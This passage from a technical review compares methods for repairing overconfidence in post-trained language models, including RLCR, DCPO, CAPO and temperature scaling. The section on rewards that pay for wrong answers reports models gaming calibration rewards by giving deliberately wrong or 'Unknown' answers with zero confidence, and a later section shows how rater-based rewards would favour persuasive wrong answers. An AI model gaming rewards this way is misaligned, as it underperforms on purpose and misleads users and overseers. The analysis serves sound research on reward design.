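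PPO's built-in limit restricts how far one update can move the model from its most recent version, but many small updates can still move it any distance from where it started. A closer counterpart to the DPO cap would stop rewarding a correct response once its probability had risen by a set factor relative to the starting model.

A limit tight enough to matter would also restrict learning. If the log-odds of solving a problem can rise by at most 3.8, a model that starts with a 1% success rate can reach only 31%, while one that starts at 50% can reach 98%. An entropy-dependent cap would be tightest where the starting model is least sure, often on the problems where it has the most to learn. For long solutions, the entropy of the first token wouldn't measure this uncertainty well, because that token mostly reflects how the model usually begins an explanation.

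A cap is easier to justify for preference data than for correctness data. One rater's choice between two responses is weak evidence, but DPO treats it as if every rater would agree. When a check confirms that 17 is the right answer, it is fine for the model to become certain of 17. The harm comes when that certainty spreads to questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

A cap might limit this spread of overconfidence. The Mistral model trained on chat preferences and made its additional errors on trivia, so restricting training on one kind of prompt reduced overconfidence on another. A cap could do the same for a model that trains on mathematics and answers factual questions. A test would need to compare capped and uncapped RLVR runs at equal accuracy on the training problems, because a cap that only slowed learning would also produce fewer confident errors.

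### Matching the raters' split

Xiao and colleagues proposed their 2024 repair, preference matching, for questions on which people legitimately disagree. It replaces the KL penalty, which ties the trained model to the starting model's preferences, with an entropy term:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\bigr], \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

The starting model no longer appears in the second formula, which gives the best $\pi$. If raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, an accurate reward model scores A higher by $\ln 1.5$, and the trained model gives A 60% of the time, however strongly it favoured A before training. They prove that no other penalty that depends only on a response's probability has this property, apart from those that differ only by terms that don't affect the optimum.

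The pure version failed on real text. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the reward model scores them unreliably, so the entropy term gave too much probability to nonsense. For the small OPT-1.3B model, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, where lower usually means more natural) was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. The recommended version applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and the KL penalty to the rest.

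With this version, the average KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama's average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The experiments didn't measure accuracy or ECE, so they don't show whether the models became better calibrated on questions with right answers. The paper recommends matching preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

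That restriction rules out most of RLVR. When raters split 60–40, the model can learn to reproduce that proportion, but an automatic check returns 1 for the right answer every time. Suppose a question has ten possible responses, one of them right. With rewards of 1 and 0, preference matching gives the right one a probability of $e/(e+9)$, or 23%. With Tulu 3's reward of 10, it gives 99.96%. These probabilities depend on the size of the reward and the number of wrong responses, neither of which measures the model's uncertainty about the question. With rewards of 1 and 0, even a model that had been right 90% of the time would drop to 23%.

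Questions about chance events do have a distribution of outcomes for the model to match, but preference matching doesn't recover it from right-or-wrong rewards. If an event happens 70% of the time, answering "yes" earns 0.7 on average and "no" earns 0.3. Preference matching then gives "yes" a probability of about 60% instead of 70%.

The entropy term could still help keep solutions varied in RLVR, which might counteract the loss of variety that Gai and colleagues describe. All correct responses earn the same reward, so the formula gives them equal probability, whereas the KL penalty preserves the starting model's preference for the familiar method. But a model that spreads all its probability over ten ways of reaching the same wrong answer still has a sampled confidence of 1 in that answer.

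### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Calibration-aware fine-tuning is the easiest repair to carry over to correctness rewards. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) applies it after preference training has finished, arguing that developers often have access only to the final model, so a repair shouldn't require changes to RLHF or DPO. The paper attributes the miscalibration to preference collapse spreading to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

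The basic version uses SFT to train the model on multiple-choice questions from one subject, such as medicine, with the correct letter as the target. A variant also trains the model to predict the text of the question, so that it learns more about the subject.

The regularised version adds a second term to the loss that pulls confidence towards measured accuracy. At each epoch, the training code groups the questions by the model's highest option probability and calculates each group's accuracy. If the model answers 200 questions with a confidence between 0.9 and 1 and gets 140 of them right, the added term pulls its confidence on those questions towards 0.7.

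Xiao and colleagues report that the method cut the ECE of preference-trained models from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. They added the term because they found that further fine-tuning for accuracy eventually made calibration worse. They explain this with a theoretical accuracy threshold above which a model can't have zero ECE. The threshold is doubtful, at least for the confidence of the chosen option, because a model can reach zero ECE without changing its answers by giving each one a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the model starts to memorise the training answers, and cross-entropy then keeps raising its confidence in them.

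This repair uses right-or-wrong labels, which an automatic check can supply, rather than opinions. GRPO uses such labels to raise the probability of answers that earned a 1. The repair uses them in cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, and in an added term based on the accuracy of a whole group of answers. Checking 200 answers given with about 70% confidence can show whether that confidence was justified, which checking one answer can't. The method also doesn't depend on what made the model overconfident, so there is no obvious reason for it to fail on short answers after RLVR. The SFT repair in *Know When You're Wrong* supports this, although the training history of its starting model is uncertain.

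Long reasoning is the harder case. Yaldiz and colleagues showed that after a chain of reasoning, the final letter's probability mostly repeats the conclusion of the text before it. Training that probability towards 0.7 would require the model to put 0.3 on letters that contradict the conclusion it just reached, and training it on bare-letter answers would only calibrate the answers it gives without reasoning. A developer could group questions by sampled confidence instead, but lowering sampled confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 means changing how often entire chains of reasoning end in a given answer, which the paper's loss cannot do.

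A researcher could test part of this with little compute by applying the same fine-tuning to the Tulu 3 weights from before and after the RLVR stage, then comparing the remaining ECE on short factual questions and on reasoning problems.

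## Do repairs made for correctness rewards work with preference feedback?

A correctness reward scores an answer the same whether the model is sure or unsure. Most repairs therefore have the model state its confidence as a number and also reward the accuracy of that number. Developers can do this because an automatic check shows whether the answer was right. With preference feedback, they can compare the number only with a rater's opinion or a reward model's prediction of that opinion.

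### A reward for honest numbers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the correctness reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

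$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$, so the model earns the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The table shows this for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
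| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

PPO-C's linear reward, by contrast, paid most for full confidence in this situation.

Under RLCR, a model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so raising $p$ always increases its reward. Raising $p$ from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. A plain correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases, so RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard problems.

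Damani and colleagues started from the pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B and trained it with GRPO, without a KL penalty and without the division by the standard deviation that made predictions overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with it and then a confidence number.

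| Training questions | Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| | Six other datasets | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| | Five other datasets | Correctness | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
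| | | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, because the correctness-trained model had no training in stating its confidence as a number. But prompting doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers gave the correctness-trained HotpotQA model the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The averages for other datasets hide large errors in both directions. On SimpleQA, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model got 12% right with an ECE of 0.34, so its average confidence was at most 0.46. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right with an ECE of 0.30, so its average confidence was at least 0.61. Its accuracy differed by 79 points between the two datasets, but its confidence probably differed by only about 15. The correctness-trained model had a much lower ECE on CommonsenseQA (0.09) because it was almost always sure and happened to be right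 on most of the questions.

RLCR also worked on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. On HotpotQA, the model's ECE was 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after training on correctness alone. For Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after training on correctness alone. AUROC after RLCR was only 0.58 for both models, compared with 0.69 when RLCR started from pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Earlier post-training may have left less information for RLCR to use, but the models come from different families, so the gap could have other causes.

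### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A model rewarded only for accurate confidence can get the maximum reward by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the squared-error term, its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect.

Adding a correctness bonus prevents this only if the bonus is large enough. Suppose the reward is $\lambda c - S(q,c)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule and $\lambda$ is the bonus for a right answer. Damani and colleagues prove that an honest model always gains from a better chance of being right if

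$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

For squared error, the left side is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Log loss is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so the left side is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. This grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough for every $p$.

The next table shows the average reward for a model that answers as well as it can and states its true chance of being correct. The bonus is 1 in all three columns, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

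| Chance of being right | Bonus minus squared error | Bonus minus twice the squared error | Bonus minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With log loss, a model does better by answering wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. With doubled squared error, which is bounded, the threshold is 50%. A bounded score can therefore also be gamed if its weight is too high relative to the bonus.

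Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem with log loss in an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but could also give an invalid answer. With log loss, it learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. With squared error, it kept guessing and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, log loss did not cause this behavior, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the standard version.

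*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards and compared its accuracy on questions of different difficulty. Their altered version of HotpotQA leaves out two sources at random, and DeepMath contains hard mathematics problems.

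| Questions | Correctness only | RLCR's reward | Doubled squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all sources | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Altered HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Altered HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Altered HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |

The losses are proportionally largest on hard questions and larger for log loss than for doubled squared error, as the calculation predicts. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with zero confidence. Reducing the weight on log loss to about 0.19 avoided the problem, because a deliberately wrong answer then earns more reward on average than a real attempt only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

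### Credit for abstaining

Another repair gives partial credit for "I don't know". Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, this gave an ECE of 0.31, only slightly better than the correctness reward's 0.37. This kind of reward trains the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%, but not to distinguish 60% from 95%.

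Covering every threshold at once leads back to RLCR. Kalai and colleagues propose a quiz that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\frac{t}{1-t}$ for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Stating a confidence of $q$ amounts to answering in every quiz with a threshold below $q$ and abstaining in the others. If each quiz has a weight of $2(1-t)$, the total reward is

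$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{if wrong}$$

These are RLCR's two rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that other weights also reward honest confidence without rewarding wrong answers. Some of these weights penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as expected.

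### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B became more confident under GRPO. They argue that using one reward for both accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. In their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. A correctness reward trains only the part before the marker, and a calibration reward trains only the confidence.

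The calibration reward is $-|q - T|$, where the target $T$ combines whether this answer was right with the share of the group's answers to the same question that were right. The group's share is less noisy, and the answer's own result helps the model distinguish between attempts.

| Training | Accuracy, five mathematics sets | ECE, five mathematics sets | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
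| GRPO on correctness, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% | 0.556 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% | 0.823 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% | 0.914 |

DCPO and RLCR have similar ECE, so DCPO's advantage is mainly in accuracy. RLCR matched GRPO on the easier MATH problems but lost accuracy on AIME, as expected from the weak incentive on hard problems. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. Without separate training, DCPO's accuracy dropped to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258, which is good evidence that the separation helps.

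The proof of a conflict is less convincing because it treats accuracy as a fixed target, when training for accuracy raises it. Ma and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed confidence, which tends to be higher for right responses than for wrong ones. Training for accuracy moves probability to the right responses and so raises average confidence, which is the wrong direction for an overconfident model if accuracy stays fixed. Suppose right responses have an average confidence of 0.98 and wrong ones 0.90. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong to right responses raises average confidence by 0.08 points and accuracy by a full point, so the gap between them narrows. The average confidence of right and wrong responses can't differ by more than 1, so under these assumptions the step never widens the gap.

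Tan and colleagues point out that Ma and colleagues' calibration reward also isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a group's answers are right, the target averages that accuracy with each answer's own correctness, and the model can't tell which answers are right. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Because 0.85 is the more common target, the model minimizes its expected absolute error by stating 0.85 instead of 0.70. Training lasted only about 120 steps, which may partly explain the good measured results.

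### Other ways to train confidence

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains a model to give two confidence scores, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. It subtracts a penalty from RLCR's reward. For a right answer, the penalty is the squared difference between the two scores, and for a wrong answer it is the square of the reasoning score, each multiplied by a weight.

This penalty pushes answer confidence below the true chance of being right. If both weights are 1 and the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, the best answer confidence is

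$$q = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}$$

For a 70% chance, that is 0.58. The bias could still help on unfamiliar questions, where models usually remain overconfident after RLCR. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six datasets outside mathematics. ECE was 0.50 after correctness training (47.6% accuracy), 0.20 after RLCR (46.0%) and 0.16 after RL-ARC (47.3%). On mathematics, RL-ARC also had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.18 against 0.22).

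Wang and colleagues leave stated confidence alone and train token-probability confidence. Their method, CAPO (calibration-aware policy optimization), is the modified GRPO that avoided the decline in ranking. It compares a right and a wrong response to the same question and uses the loss

$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{-d/\tau}\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the right response's lead in average log-probability per token and $\tau$ controls how quickly the pressure fades. At $\tau = 0.5$, a pair with a lead of 2 gets about 3% of the weight of a pair that is wrongly ordered by 0.2. CAPO therefore concentrates on pairs that are still in the wrong order, whereas GRPO pays no attention to the lead.

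After CAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a 0.79 chance of ranking a right response to an AIME 2025 question above a wrong one to the same question, compared with 0.54 after GRPO. Accuracy with CAPO was similar or better. Adding only CAPO's filter for unreliable responses to GRPO didn't improve the ranking, so the improvement depends on CAPO's new loss. CAPO doesn't try to make the probabilities match accuracy.

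*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for one confidence score before it reasons and another after it answers. It rewards the early score for matching the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the late score for matching whether this answer is right. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut ECE on a mathematics set by 52.5% compared with the best single-score method, and accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best. The early score could help a system decide whether to start a long calculation. After ordinary GRPO, Li and colleagues' early measure of confidence tended to be higher on problems the model was less likely to solve.

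### When a rater replaces the check

Damani and colleagues' proof works for any yes-or-no signal, so a developer could use RLCR with a rater who accepts or rejects each answer. The best confidence for the model to state would then be the chance that the rater accepts its answer. This equals the chance that the answer is right only if the rater can recognise right answers.

If raters accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right has a chance $0.6 + 0.3p$ of being accepted.

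| Chance that the answer is right | Confidence that earns the most |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 100% | 90% |

A model trained to the optimum would state 60% confidence in an answer that is certainly wrong, because its stated confidence would perfectly match how often raters approve such answers, even though it would be badly calibrated to the truth.

In this example, the answers stay in the right order, because an answer that is more likely to be right always gets a higher confidence. The order can be wrong when raters judge some subjects better than others. Suppose they accept only 5% of wrong answers in arithmetic but 60% in history. A history answer with a 30% chance of being right would get a confidence of 0.69, higher than the 0.475 for an arithmetic answer with a 50% chance.

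The reward would also affect which answer the model gives. A persuasive wrong answer that raters accept 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average, while a right answer that looks odd to them and is accepted half the time earns 0.25. The model would learn to give the wrong answer and to state more confidence in it than it would in the right one.

Preference data create a further problem because raters usually compare two responses instead of accepting or rejecting one. If stated confidence has to predict whether a response wins its comparison, it must average 50% whether 20% or 90% of the responses are right, because every pair has one winner and one loser.

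CAPO would similarly lose its purpose with preference feedback. Its loss is the same function as DPO's, with $1/\tau$ in place of $\beta$, although DPO measures the whole response's probability relative to the starting model. If raters chose the better response in each pair, CAPO would teach the model to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones, which DPO already does.

The methods should carry over when raters have a reliable way to judge, such as a reference answer or enough time and expertise to check each claim. A language model can act as the judge under the same condition. Damani and colleagues used one to grade some of their tests and gave it the right answer to compare with.

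Automatic checks also make mistakes, and Tan and colleagues warn that these can carry over into the model's confidence. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues gave credit only for an exact match with the reference, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. If that happened to 10% of right answers, a model that was always right would learn to state 90% confidence. This could partly explain the low confidence on CommonsenseQA, where a more lenient judge graded the answers.

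### Long and open-ended answers

Many chat responses have no single right answer, but a developer could grade them against a rubric with a score between 0 and 1. Squared error still works for the stated number, since the model does best by stating the average score it expects. But if the score also replaces the correctness bonus, the expected reward for an honest model is the average score minus its variance. A response that always gets half marks earns 0.5, while one that gets full marks half the time and zero the other half earns 0.25 on average. RLCR would therefore favour safe, mediocre responses. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

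Scoring each claim in a response separately avoids this, but the developer then has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a response contains two claims with a 90% chance of being right and one with a 50% chance. If the model states its confidence in each honestly, the rewards are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.25, for an average of 0.62. Dropping the doubtful claim raises the average to 0.81, even if that claim would have been useful with a warning attached. Adding the rewards instead gives 1.87 with the claim and 1.62 without it. But then any extra claim with some chance of being right raises the total, so the model is rewarded for padding its answers.

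Tan and colleagues describe a claim-by-claim method that attaches a confidence score to each sentence and applies log loss to that score based on whether a judge finds the sentence correct. *LoVeC* also applied DPO training to long answers. Both methods depend on a judge that can check facts, so they are closer to correctness training on longer text than to training on people's preferences.

Listener-aware training comes closer to preference feedback. Damani and colleagues describe *LACIE* (2024), by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, as rewarding a speaker model based on how confident a listener model is in its answer. According to Tan and colleagues, the method uses preference modelling and made the model abstain more often when unsure. Unlike a reward for a separate confidence score, it acts on the wording that a listener responds to. The developer still needs to know which answers are right,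 because rewarding the listener's confidence alone would train the speaker to be persuasive.

### Would the tone change, and would it last?

RLCR's score depends on the answer and the stated confidence, so, like a plain correctness reward, it gives the model no direct reason to hedge its answer. The training could still affect tone indirectly, because the model practises writing about its uncertainty before it states its confidence. DCPO is less likely to have this effect, because its calibration reward trains only the words after the answer.

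Damani and colleagues tested accuracy and stated confidence but not the tone of ordinary answers. A researcher could test tone by asking RLCR and correctness-trained models the same questions without requesting a number, then having readers decide whether to rely on each answer, as Zhou and colleagues did. The result would matter most for chat products, where users rarely ask for a confidence score. A developer could also have the software show the model's stated confidence next to the answer, so that users don't have to depend on tone.

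Models can carry an answer format from training over to questions it doesn't suit. Damani and colleagues briefly trained one model with SFT on uncertainty analyses, then with RLCR on mathematics. On questions from other subjects, it often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote a seemingly random number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this raised its accuracy on those questions from 43.8% to 49.8%.

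Preference training after RLCR could also undo some of the gain. If the preference data contain no confidence scores, the reward doesn't directly favour higher numbers, although sharpening might still reduce their variety. If the data do contain scores, the reward could directly favour higher ones, since Leng and colleagues found that reward models are biased towards high confidence scores. Suppose a reward model gives the same answer 0.5 more reward when it comes with "95%" than with "70%". With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of writing "95%" rather than "70%" by $e^5$, or about 150.

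A developer can reduce this risk by removing the stated confidence from a response before the reward model scores it, as PPO-C does. They could also run RLCR last in place of ordinary RLVR, which is the final stage in Tulu 3. The OLMo-2 result suggests that this can work on a model that has already been through post-training. To measure how much of RLCR's calibration gains a later preference stage would undo, a researcher could run ordinary DPO on the RLCR models released by Damani and colleagues and compare stated confidence before and after.

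## Can confidence be repaired after training, whatever the cause?

A developer may have a finished model and no record of how much preference feedback or correctness reward went into it. SFT after reinforcement learning can still help, but it changes the model's weights. Other repairs leave the weights unchanged and use only the model's outputs or internal activations. These repairs don't depend on what caused the overconfidence, but they can separate wrong answers from right ones only if the two still differ in something the developer can measure.

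### Rescaling with one constant

Temperature scaling is the simplest of these repairs. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_i$ by the same constant $T$ before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions with known answers. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities. The most likely option stays the most likely, so accuracy doesn't change.

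Suppose two models each answer 200 yes-or-no questions and get 152 right. Model A gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.999 and the other half 0.80. Model B gives every answer 0.999.

| Answers | Confidence before | Share right | Best temperature | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first 100 | 0.999 | 91% | 3 | 0.91 |
| Model A, other 100 | 0.80 | 61% | 3 | 0.61 |
| Model B, all 200 | 0.999 | 76% | 6 | 0.76 |

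ECE falls to zero for both models, from 0.14 for model A and 0.24 for model B. AUROC stays at 0.71 for A and 0.50 for B. A system that calls in a human when confidence is below 0.75 can now catch 39 of model A's 48 errors. With model B, any threshold sends either every answer or none to the human.

With more than two options, a single temperature can also change how questions rank by confidence. If training had raised the probabilities to the same power on every question, one temperature could undo the sharpening completely, including any change in ranking. But there is no reason to expect real training to be that uniform.

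Temperature scaling often works well on short decisions. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found that every general-purpose model it tested was substantially overconfident. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. In a yes-or-no decision, a temperature of 9 turns a probability of 99.9% into 68%. Fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the rates of false alarms or misses. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for yes-or-no judgments about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, and AUROC hardly changed.

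The correction also has to suit the questions the model will get. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident by different amounts in different subjects, and that the developer has to refit the temperature when the questions change. This limits the method's use for chatbots, whose users ask about all kinds of subjects.

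### When the ranking is gone

Models trained on correctness rewards can look like model B. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA. The correctness-trained model's stated confidence averaged 1.00 on questions that all three of their trained models got right and 0.98 on questions that all three got wrong.

In a test on medical exam questions, this model was supposed to answer only when its stated confidence was above a threshold, and the goal was for 75% of those answers to be right. Across all the questions, its accuracy was between 57% and 59%. Even the answers with the maximum confidence were right only 66.6% of the time, so no threshold reached the goal. Temperature scaling lowered the maximum confidence from 1.0 to 0.62, but the same answers still had the highest confidence, so their accuracy stayed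 at 66.6%.

Two models that had trained with confidence in the reward did better. One used RLCR's reward for honestly stated confidence. The other used Luo and colleagues' method, which ranks a batch of responses by stated confidence and gives larger rewards and penalties to those near the top. On a validation set, each model had a confidence threshold that met the goal. On new questions, Luo and colleagues' method got 78.9% right on the 3.0% of questions it answered, while RLCR got 72.2% right on 1.4%. Luo and colleagues count this as a failure for RLCR, but 1.4% of the 1,273 test questions is only 18 answers. RLCR got 13 of them right, and 14 would have met the goal.

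On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had lower ECE than the paper's own model (0.05 against 0.24), but the latter's confidence scores ranked answers better. A developer could fit a temperature to those scores after training to correct their level.

### Changing how the model answers

Other repairs try to get a better answer, or an admission of doubt, from the same weights. Huang and colleagues tested five of them on 4,422 answers from four post-trained models. All the answers had a token-probability confidence of at least 0.95, and half were wrong. One repair added an instruction to say "I do not know" when unsure, and another asked the model to review its answer in a second turn. A third sampled five answers and abstained if fewer than 60% agreed. The fourth, DoLa, subtracted part of an earlier layer's scores from the final scores. The fifth abstained when the entropy of the model's output was above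 a threshold.

Each cell gives the share of wrong answers that the method removed, followed by the share of right answers that it kept.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to admit doubt | 7.8%, 97.2% | 74.8%, 65.2% | 5.0%, 98.7% | 18.3%, 92.0% |
| Second look at the answer | 6.8%, 99.2% | 6.0%, 99.3% | 13.4%, 93.6% | 99.5%, 1.9% |
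| Agreement among five samples | 6.3%, 99.0% | 1.5%, 100% | 5.2%, 99.5% | 4.6%, 98.6% |
| DoLa | 6.2%, 99.5% | 5.7%, 80.5% | 3.4%, 99.0% | 2.2%, 98.3% |
| Entropy threshold | 8.3%, 97.7% | 7.7%, 98.3% | 7.4%, 98.7% | 4.8%, 99.0% |

When Huang and colleagues required methods to keep at least 97% of the right answers, none removed more than 8.3% of the errors. Even this may overstate the benefit, because having the model answer again in the ordinary way removed between 0.5% and 3.7%. The maximum was 8.3% in both their main comparison, on Llama-3-8B, and their four-model comparison. DoLa reached it in the main comparison but never exceeded 6.2% in the four-model one.

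The ceiling depends on the 97% rule. Asking Qwen3-8B to admit doubt removed three quarters of its confident errors and a third of its right answers. In ordinary use, about 74% of that model's high-confidence answers were right, so out of 100 such answers the instruction would remove about 20 wrong ones and 26 right ones. That would be a bad trade in a trivia game but could be a good one where a wrong answer does serious harm. Discarding the least confident fifth of the high-confidence answers removed about 30% of the errors and 17% of the right answers for Mistral, and 37% and 14% for Qwen, calculated from the accuracy before and after.

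The weak result for agreement among samples fits what Huang and colleagues found for disagreement among samples, where AUROC fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. This happens because post-trained models often repeat their mistakes. When the researchers sampled again at a temperature of 0.7, Mistral gave the same wrong name 68% of the time and Qwen 72%. The right name came up in at most 7% of the new samples.

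Sample agreement may do better on ordinary questions than on these confident errors. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, samples can't differ much, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. Token-probability confidence reached 0.66 and 0.72 on the same answers, so it still partly separated correct answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

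A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

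They first used the probabilities of the four answer letters as confidence and ran the instruction-tuned models with and without the chat template. They then showed the model one option at a time and asked how likely it was to be right. The model answered with true or false (whose probability gave the confidence), with a percentage, or with one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The prompt put the option either in the model's own turn of the conversation, as if the model had just said it, or in the user's message. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

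| Setting | Answer letters | True or false | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruction-tuned, no template | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| With template, answer in the model's turn | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| With template, answer in the user's message | | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

With answer letters, instruction tuning added 13.1 percentage points of ECE and the template added another 2.7, about a sixth of the total gap. The template mattered much more in Huang and colleagues' tests, where dropping it removed 47% to 83% of the high-confidence errors. In both studies, the changed weights did harm even without the template.

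The models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the same answer came from the user. The difference averaged 16 points for true or false, 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Moving the answer to the user's message closed about half of the ECE gap to the base model for true or false and about 80% for percentages. With phrases, the instruction-tuned models were then better calibrated than the base models. The effect also appeared on grade-school mathematics, MMLU questions without options, and TruthfulQA. In GPT-5.2, attributing the answer to the user lowered ECE by 8 to 11 points.

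The weights are the same under both prompts, so part of the measured gap between base and post-trained models comes from the conversational format, not from the feedback's effect on the model's ability to recognize its own errors. A study will find more overconfidence if it has a chat model rate its own answer than if it presents the same answer as someone else's. But training must have taught the model to treat its own turn differently, and this experiment can't show whether SFT, preference feedback or correctness rewards did so. Running both prompts on the public Tulu 3 checkpoints would help identify which stage was responsible.

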